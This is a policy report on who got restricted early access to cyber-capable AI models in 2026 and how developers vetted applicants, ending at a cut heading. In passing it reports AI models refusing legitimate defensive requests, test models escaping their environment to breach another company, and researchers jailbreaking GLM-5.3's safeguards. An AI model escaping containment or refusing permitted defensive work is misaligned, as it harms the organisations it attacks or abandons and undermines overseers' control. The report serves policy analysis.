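# Who Gets Early Access to AI Models with Dangerous Capabilities, and on What Terms

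## What restricted early access is, and the models it has been used for

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it would give about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that can find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. It did not plan to release the model to the public. In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic chose the organisations that would get access. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and refers to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

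This is restricted access, the release of a model, or of some of its functions, only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. In 2026, developers have used it mainly for dangerous-capability models, meaning models that can give substantial help with serious harm, here cyberattacks or biological weapons. Project Glasswing is also a defender-first release, because it gave the model to people who protect systems before the public could use it. Anthropic expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to have comparable models before long, and it wanted defenders to find and fix the worst flaws by then. The defenders' head start is the time between their first use of a capability and attackers' first use of a comparable one.

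Mythos Preview is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic did not train it to hack. According to Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, its hacking skill came with improvements in reasoning about code and working alone. A user gives the model a program and a brief request. The model looks for likely weak points in the code, tests each one, and reports its findings with a working exploit.

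A vulnerability is a security flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. Anthropic's announcement gives examples of both. The model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it chained several vulnerabilities into an exploit that gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

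Outside tests also show a jump in hacking ability. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level hacking exercises set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and that no model could solve any a year earlier. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time.

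### Why attack and defence need the same skills

Repairing a program and breaking into it both require finding its flaws. Security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to decide which repairs are urgent, and companies pay testers to break into their own networks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The same request could lead to a patch or to a break-in.

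Biology has the same difficulty. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use as carriers. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. This ability is useful for developing gene therapies, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

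Developers try to separate good uses of a model from bad ones with safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving harmful help. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests or answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

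Safeguards also fail by refusing honest users. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help against the attack, got refusals, and turned to an open-source Chinese model. A classifier's information is mostly limited to the request and its context. With restricted access, a developer also has information about who is asking, so it can relax the safeguards for only some people.

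### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Restricted access depends on where the model runs. Users of Mythos send their requests to servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore check identities, keep logs, filter requests and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes matching access to risk. It would allow access to the most capable systems only under these conditions, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

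Access can end quickly. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use two new models, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company responded by disabling both worldwide. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the order dates from 12 June and ended on 30 June.

A developer can do none of this with an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so the developer cannot later withdraw access. Users can also retrain their own copy to remove its safeguards. In February, OpenAI already expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. If that is right, restricting access to a hosted model does little more than delay the spread of such capabilities.

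Hosting also has weaknesses. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the company may be less able to see who is using a model and why when requests come through another firm's platform. A competitor can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

The best-known early case of staged release was GPT-2, a text generator whose weights OpenAI published in steps. OpenAI could stop after any step, but it could not recall weights it had already published. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, for fear that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, while selected research partners worked with the largest. It published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

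In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. He says OpenAI withheld GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless, because it did not know what effect the model would have, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger, that Mythos would supply exploits for nearly all important software.

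### The parties and what they want

Restricting access lowers the chance that a developer's model causes a disaster. It also reduces sales, although approved users are still customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and set a price for use after that.

Defenders want early access to a model that will answer their requests. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Software maintainers, who make the repairs, need usable reports and enough people to handle them. Many open-source projects rely on volunteers or small foundations, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million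 in credits for organisations that help these projects.

The US government, the home government of the leading Western developers, wants to test the models, defend its own networks with them and keep them from rivals. It was not well organised at first. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported in late April that the National Security Agency had Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not. Meanwhile, OpenAI was courting the same agencies, and Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the federal government.

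By summer the government also had a say over other users' access. In June, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 Sol model to a few partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, says more directly that the administration had to approve the customers. Quartz (2026) also describes a "government-curated access list". OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it as a long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

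Allied governments need to protect their banks and power grids, and they depend on American companies for the strongest models. Mosk quotes the Governor of the Bank of England as saying that Mythos might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that two allied bodies, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access.

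Huawei, Lenovo, Yandex and Kaspersky could not have joined Project Glasswing because Anthropic's terms already barred Chinese and Russian companies. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software, often for a bounty, could also use only public models. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. These researchers would like a way to qualify for early access, and many of them are defenders in the ordinary sense.

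Attackers want the capability by any available route, including a jailbreak, an approved user's account or a comparable model from elsewhere. They already use AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents built on Anthropic's tools against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling most of the tactical work.

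### The range of options

The strictest option is not to release the model at all. OpenAI deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in, though this is an imperfect example because the problem was the model's own behaviour in testing, not what users might do with it. Every developer also has models that only its staff can use for a while. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that these were about two months ahead of the most capable public models in early 2026.

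The next kind of access is for the government alone, and the 2026 example is a policy rather than a particular model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary scheme in which agencies get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, the organisations approved to use it before general release.

The April release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example of release to selected defenders. A developer can instead publish its criteria and let people apply. OpenAI did this with Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot it started in February and expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic has since moved toward this approach. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October. An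 independent researcher with a government photo ID can apply for the lowest, and existing Glasswing members go to the highest.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June with some functions withheld. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, or about most of biology and chemistry, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so one model can be offered at two levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same pairing for the current generation, with the Mythos version open to vetted security and life-science users.

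Another variant gives users the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, have been able to scan code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

There is no clear case from 2026 of a model at the level of Mythos being fully released. The closest is Claude Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and was released to the public in February without classifiers that block cyber requests.

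Capability alone did not determine how tightly a developer restricted a model. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of "Critical", a cyber danger threshold in its safety policy, yet only a small group could use the model at first. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this means Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release with stronger protections. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders got it first and paying customers were to follow within days, while the strongest cyber functions remained limited to a small group of testers.

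### Timeline, February to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot | OpenAI |
| March | Anthropic accidentally exposes a draft post about Mythos | Nolan |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI widens Trusted Access for Cyber and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber | OpenAI |
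| April | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to the federal government and critical defenders | Nextgov |
| 19 May | IBM announces that it has joined Project Glasswing | Mosk |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing | SiliconANGLE |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
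| 12 June | US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 takes effect | Digital Policy Alert |
| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| 26 June | US government allows Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders | O'Brien |
| 30 June | Commerce Department ends the export order | Digital Policy Alert |
| Early July | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol after a US government evaluation | Quartz |
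| July | OpenAI discloses that models in testing breached Hugging Face | Axios |
| Early August | OpenAI delays Astra | Axios |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber and two Daybreak tiers | Axios |
| 21 August | Anthropic makes Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security | Anthropic |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical for cybersecurity | OpenAI |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
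| 6 October | Anthropic opens the three-tier Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic introduces Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted users | Anthropic |
| 15 December (scheduled) | Anthropic tightens log-in rules for the program's lowest tier | Anthropic |

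## Deciding whether a head start for defenders is worth giving

Anthropic's case for giving Mythos Preview to defenders first has roughly the following form:

1. The model is much better at finding or exploiting flaws than anything attackers can already use.
2. Attackers will get a comparable model before long, whatever this developer does.
3. Until then, restricting access keeps the capability from most attackers.
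4. In that time, defenders can fix a worthwhile share of the flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit.
5. The harm this prevents is greater than the harm that restriction causes.
6. Therefore, the developer should give the model to defenders before the public.

The case for a head start assumes that attackers don't yet have equally good tools but eventually will. Restriction would only hinder honest users if attackers already had such tools, and if they were never going to catch up, there would be no hurry and the developer could keep the model to itself.

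### Structured access and differential access

Before Mythos, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had already proposed that developers let people use AI systems, preferably through a cloud service, instead of distributing the software. The developer must limit what users can do and prevent them from bypassing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones.

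Differential access adds a second aim, which is to shape who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Researchers set out this framework for cybersecurity in 2025. They objected that developers often decided on access by considering how criminals might use a capability, without considering whether important defenders could safely adopt it. They described three approaches.

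"Promote access" is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly, and may also subsidise its use by defenders who lack money or staff. "Manage access" is for capabilities in the middle of the range. The developer checks who users are and gives different groups access to different functions, which takes more work to run and may require new technical controls. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. The framework still favours giving some defenders access in this case, but only a few, who are closely monitored.

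The choice depends on the model's capabilities, the defenders available and the developer's goal. Capability serves as a proxy for risk because real-world risk is hard to estimate directly. The framework's suggested scale, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skills of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The choice also depends on whether the defenders can use the model securely and how much everyone else relies on them. The developer's goal helps determine which users are suitable. If the goal is to clean up open-source libraries, for example, they are security researchers and the libraries' own developers.

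In these terms, Project Glasswing began as deny by default, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was managed access. Under the framework, promoting access may be better once open models match a capability. The case for restriction therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of open models and how long it stays ahead.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, reaches different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

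For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same on several tests. Epoch AI attributes the similar scores partly to tests that used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

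It is unclear how much early access to a new model helps defenders find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing's usage credits also paid for extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had reportedly already scanned.

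Epoch AI thinks the practical advantage in finding flaws comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), saying that Mythos scans large amounts of code faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms.

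The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for building exploits but only partly for finding flaws. Defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, while the largest jump in capability was in turning flaws into attacks. This favours arrangements like Claude Security, which gives customers flaws and patches but no exploits, over withholding everything from everyone outside a small group.

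### How long the head start lasts

Nobody can reliably observe when attackers first use a comparable model. A developer can instead define the head start as the time from defenders' first use until a rival releases a comparable model, the restricted model leaks, or someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, whichever happens first, because attackers need only one source.

A rival's release should count as ending defenders' head start only if it makes the dangerous functions available to attackers. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that third-party testing suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. OpenAI had also restricted access to its model, so defenders kept their lead over attackers even though Anthropic lost its lead over OpenAI.

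In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. This is a poor estimate of the length of the head start, because the first partners had already been using the model for several weeks by early April. And the head start ends when one company releases such a model without effective safeguards, which could be well before many companies have one.

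Epoch AI's figure gives another rough estimate, that leading models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview in about November if progress had stayed on the earlier trend. But the trend may have changed. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 8 months in its previous estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump. If it was not a one-off, seven months is too long an estimate.

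AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI matched each open model to the closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated network attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it matched.

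AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. At first, open models did not repeat it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation of the next strong Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on any of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best models achieved it on 20 of them on average.

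The gap soon narrowed. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but other testers also rated the model highly. The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result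 for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

A stricter standard gives a later date. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Moonshot's next model as the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights.

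The head start, counted from the April announcement, was about five months if GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview, or seven to eight months if Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first comparable open model. The partners' earlier use adds several weeks to either figure. A developer planning a similar release now should not count on more than about half a year, even if nothing leaks.

### How much a head start can fix: an illustrative calculation

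These numbers are illustrative. Suppose defenders with early access find 5,000 serious flaws a month. Software makers can fix 1,500 a month, starting after two months because people must check the reports and write patches first. The makers therefore fix 1,500 flaws for each month of the head start after the second. Dividing that total by the number of flaws found gives the share fixed before attackers catch up.

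| Illustrative case | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak at month three | 15,000 | 1,500 | 10% |
| Five-month head start | 25,000 | 4,500 | 18% |
| Nine-month head start | 45,000 | 10,500 | 23% |
| Twelve-month head start | 60,000 | 15,000 | 25% |
| Nine months, with the fixing rate doubled | 45,000 | 21,000 | 47% |

Most flaws remain unfixed in every case. A leak at month three eliminates six-sevenths of the fixes that a nine-month head start would have allowed, and a head start of two months or less produces no fixes. Extending the head start from nine months to twelve adds 4,500 fixes but raises the share of discovered flaws that are fixed by only two percentage points, because defenders keep finding more flaws. That share cannot exceed 30%, the ratio of the fixing rate to the finding rate, however long the head start lasts.

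Doubling the fixing rate does far more, adding 10,500 fixes in the same nine months. A developer that can either prolong the restriction or pay for more people to repair software should therefore seriously consider paying for repairs. Anthropic, whose partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, also considers checking, disclosing and patching to be the bottleneck.

The result depends heavily on the example's assumption that all flaws are equally dangerous. If a tenth of them accounted for most of the danger and software makers fixed those first, a nine-month head start could remove most of the danger while fixing only 23% of the flaws. A model's ability to judge severity may therefore be more useful to defenders than its ability to find more flaws.

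The share of flaws fixed can also mislead. If defenders found only 1,500 flaws a month, software makers would fix the same 10,500 in nine months and nobody would be safer, but the share would be 78%. A low share may only mean that the model is good at finding flaws, so a developer should judge a programme by the number of dangerous flaws it removes.

The example also assumes that attackers' models will find the same flaws as the defenders' model. Early fixing protects less to the extent that they find different ones. The example also holds the rates of finding and fixing constant, but finding should slow as the easier flaws run out, and fixing may speed up, since many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. Finally, the example counts a flaw as fixed once the software maker has published a patch, though users still have to install it.

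### Whether early fixing prevents attacks

In February, before Mythos, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that it was unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and noted that the balance depends partly on choices about access. Project Glasswing has since provided some data.

Mosk compared firms that had Mythos Preview with the excluded Chinese technology firms. Firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures and took no longer to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The fall was mostly in flaws that attackers were already using when the public learned of them, which Mosk considers consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

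But the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change. The exploited share fell by more than half only because disclosures more than doubled. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. The main benefit of a head start should also appear after it ends, and most of the months after the launch came before GLM-5.3, when few attackers could have had a comparable model.

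What happened after the head start ended is disputed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He had expected existing risks to accelerate, with more security incidents but no new kind of disaster. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, known as "Black October", then strained the people who respond to them. Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

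The fourth premise is plausible, but the evidence so far does not show how many attacks a head start prevents. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had been fixing flaws with Mythos Preview for about five months, so the quiet September is weak evidence of what an open release in April would have done. The busy October is also inconclusive, because a wave of disclosures can come from defenders finding more flaws as well as from attackers using them. Lambert makes a good point about the gap between an exploit and actual harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit.

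### The costs of restriction

A head start most directly disadvantages the defenders who don't get access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive benefits go to those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are attractive targets and often can't do any of the three. The differential-access framework uses the term "offensive overhang" for the danger that attackers will obtain a capability by theft, from open models or through their own development before most defenders have had a chance to prepare for it.

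The usual reply, that defenders without access still benefit when others repair the software they share, is partly right. For most of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Fixing their code protects many people who will never use the model, but it does not protect an organisation's own custom software, a badly configured network, or a computer on which nobody installs updates. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, so limiting access to a small group can only be a temporary answer.

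Outside researchers were disadvantaged in a different way, because they suddenly had to compete with companies using a much better tool. Mosk estimates that researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it. But they reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software, so code that Mythos had not searched got more human attention. This weakens the objection, although it does not show whether the researchers earned as much as before.

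Another objection is that if only the developer and its chosen partners can use a model, the public has to take their word for how dangerous it is. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should read model releases and their documentation as advertising and treat them with significant scepticism.

Independent testing can partly check a developer's claims about a restricted model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier ones, at a time when performance was already improving quickly. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of the details of many flaws it could not yet disclose. A hash is a short code computed from a text that does not reveal the text. Once the details of a flaw are public, anyone can check that they match the hash, which confirms that Anthropic knew of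 the flaw in April. Outsiders still cannot repeat the search, and Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark hard enough to compare how well the top models find flaws in source code. A developer that restricts a model should expect people to doubt the claims it has not let anyone test.

Declaring a model dangerous also has marketing value, since it signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. In *Will It Mythos?* (I've done some things, 2026), a developer suspects another commercial motive: Mythos was simply too expensive to offer widely while Anthropic was short of capacity. Even Wiblin, who had made an alarming explainer video about the model, answered criticism of the video in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* by saying he was "50/50" on the question.

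These motives may well be real, but the danger may be real too. Anthropic's later conduct fits the safety explanation somewhat better than the cost explanation. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and held back mainly the cyber and biological functions, whereas a shortage of capacity would have been a reason to hold back the whole model. Capacity may have grown by then, so this is not proof. A government or customer can judge the next such announcement without settling the developer's motives, by asking for an independent comparison with the models attackers already have and an account of how many dangerous flaws the early users will be able to fix.

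## Choosing the first recipients and checking who they are

To choose the first users of their restricted models, Anthropic invited selected organisations to join Project Glasswing, while OpenAI let people apply to Trusted Access for Cyber and then checked who they were. Invitation tends to miss defenders whom the developer does not know or does not consider important enough. Verification can reach many more defenders, but it also admits some impostors and turns away some honest applicants.

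### Choosing by invitation

Ten of Anthropic's eleven outside launch partners were large companies, and the other was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the more than 40 other early members only in general terms. The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June are based in more than 15 countries.

The June group filled some of the gaps in the April group, which had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations and governments depend on. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

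The rule is sensible when a developer can supervise only a few hundred organisations, because one repair to widely used code protects everyone who installs it. But it applies to each organisation separately. Two hundred water utilities that each serve 500,000 people serve 100 million in total, yet none comes close to that figure alone. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, which outsiders cannot check.

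Inviting organisations the developer already knows makes simple impersonation difficult, but it protects much less against insiders. A partner with thousands of engineers decides which of them will use the model, and the developer may know nothing about those individuals.

### Choosing by application

When OpenAI's programme began in February, individuals could go through an automated identity check to get fewer refusals on security work. Teams that wanted more permissive models could only express interest in OpenAI's "invite-only program". When OpenAI widened the programme in April, it said it wanted clear, objective criteria and more automation, so that it would not decide arbitrarily who got access. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to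 verified users*.

In practice, OpenAI still chose some recipients itself. It first offered the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 early participants. Eight are large banks or investment firms, and five were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI has since made the programme part of Daybreak, and says the factors it now weighs include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That is a judgement about importance, much like Anthropic's. Individuals cannot apply for the higher Daybreak tier.

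The two companies therefore differed greatly in the access they offered ordinary security workers, who could apply to OpenAI but needed an invitation to join Glasswing. They differed much less in the access they offered to their most permissive models. Since October, Anthropic has also taken applications for its Mythos models through the Cyber Verification Program.

### What each check can and cannot detect

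In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) argued that a developer must be surer of each user's identity, targets and permission to test them before it can responsibly widen access. No single check establishes all three, so both companies combine several.

The first check on an individual applicant is identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's process includes a government ID check and know-your-customer checks, the kind that banks run on new clients. Anthropic asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and says that Persona, an outside identity company, collects and holds both. These checks can expose a crude forgery or a document that belongs to somebody else, and they make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. They do not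 reveal intentions, so a criminal with a genuine passport can pass, as can someone a criminal has paid to apply.

The next check is on the employer. An organisation applying to Anthropic gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account administrators must submit the application. This makes it hard for an outsider to pose as an existing company, such as a bank. It does less to stop someone who registers their own company and applies through it, so Anthropic asks more of small testing firms that want to use the model for offensive work. If such a firm lacks a recognised accreditation or similar proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with security certifications, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Meeting these requirements would be slow and expensive for a front company, but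 a patient intelligence agency could do it.

Checking the employer also leaves most employees unchecked. Under Anthropic's Team plan, approval for the lowest tier applies to every user in the organisation.

The hardest part of checking applicants is confirming that their work is authorised. A company's in-house team can show that it does security testing by offering certifications, published research or a redacted test report, along with evidence of the company's wider security programme. Anthropic prefers links to public registries that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Asking for this evidence is a good way to expose people with no real security background, but the evidence cannot show that an applicant has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic therefore asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority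 over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest applicant can falsely confirm this.

Anthropic does ask for narrower technical proof. Customers who use Claude through a cloud company run a command that shows they administer the cloud account. A developer could ask for similar proof that a user controls the system they want to test. This would catch some false claims, but it would not work for independent researchers in a company's bug bounty programme, who have permission to test systems they do not control.

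Both companies also look at the security of the applicant's accounts and devices, since an attacker who takes over an approved account gains its permissions. Individual OpenAI applicants must register a physical security key, a small device used at login to prove that the user has it. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, and OpenAI says it checks the key's model using signed information from the device. Anthropic's requirements for organisations depend on the tier and can include managed devices, controls on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, but Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its access settings meet the requirements.

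A physical key is a strong defence against stolen passwords, but it doesn't stop the key's owner from misusing the model. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that thieves could also hijack a session after login unless every request requires the key.

Renewal matters because all these facts can change. An OpenAI user who no longer has a qualifying key on the account can lose approval and may have to repeat the identity check. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. These measures respond to things the developer can observe, and wouldn't reveal that a researcher has changed jobs or that a testing firm has new owners. If access expired on a fixed date and users had to prove their employer and their work again, the developer would catch some of these changes. Expiry would also end access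 for dormant accounts, whose theft would probably go unnoticed.

### An illustrative calculation of who gets in

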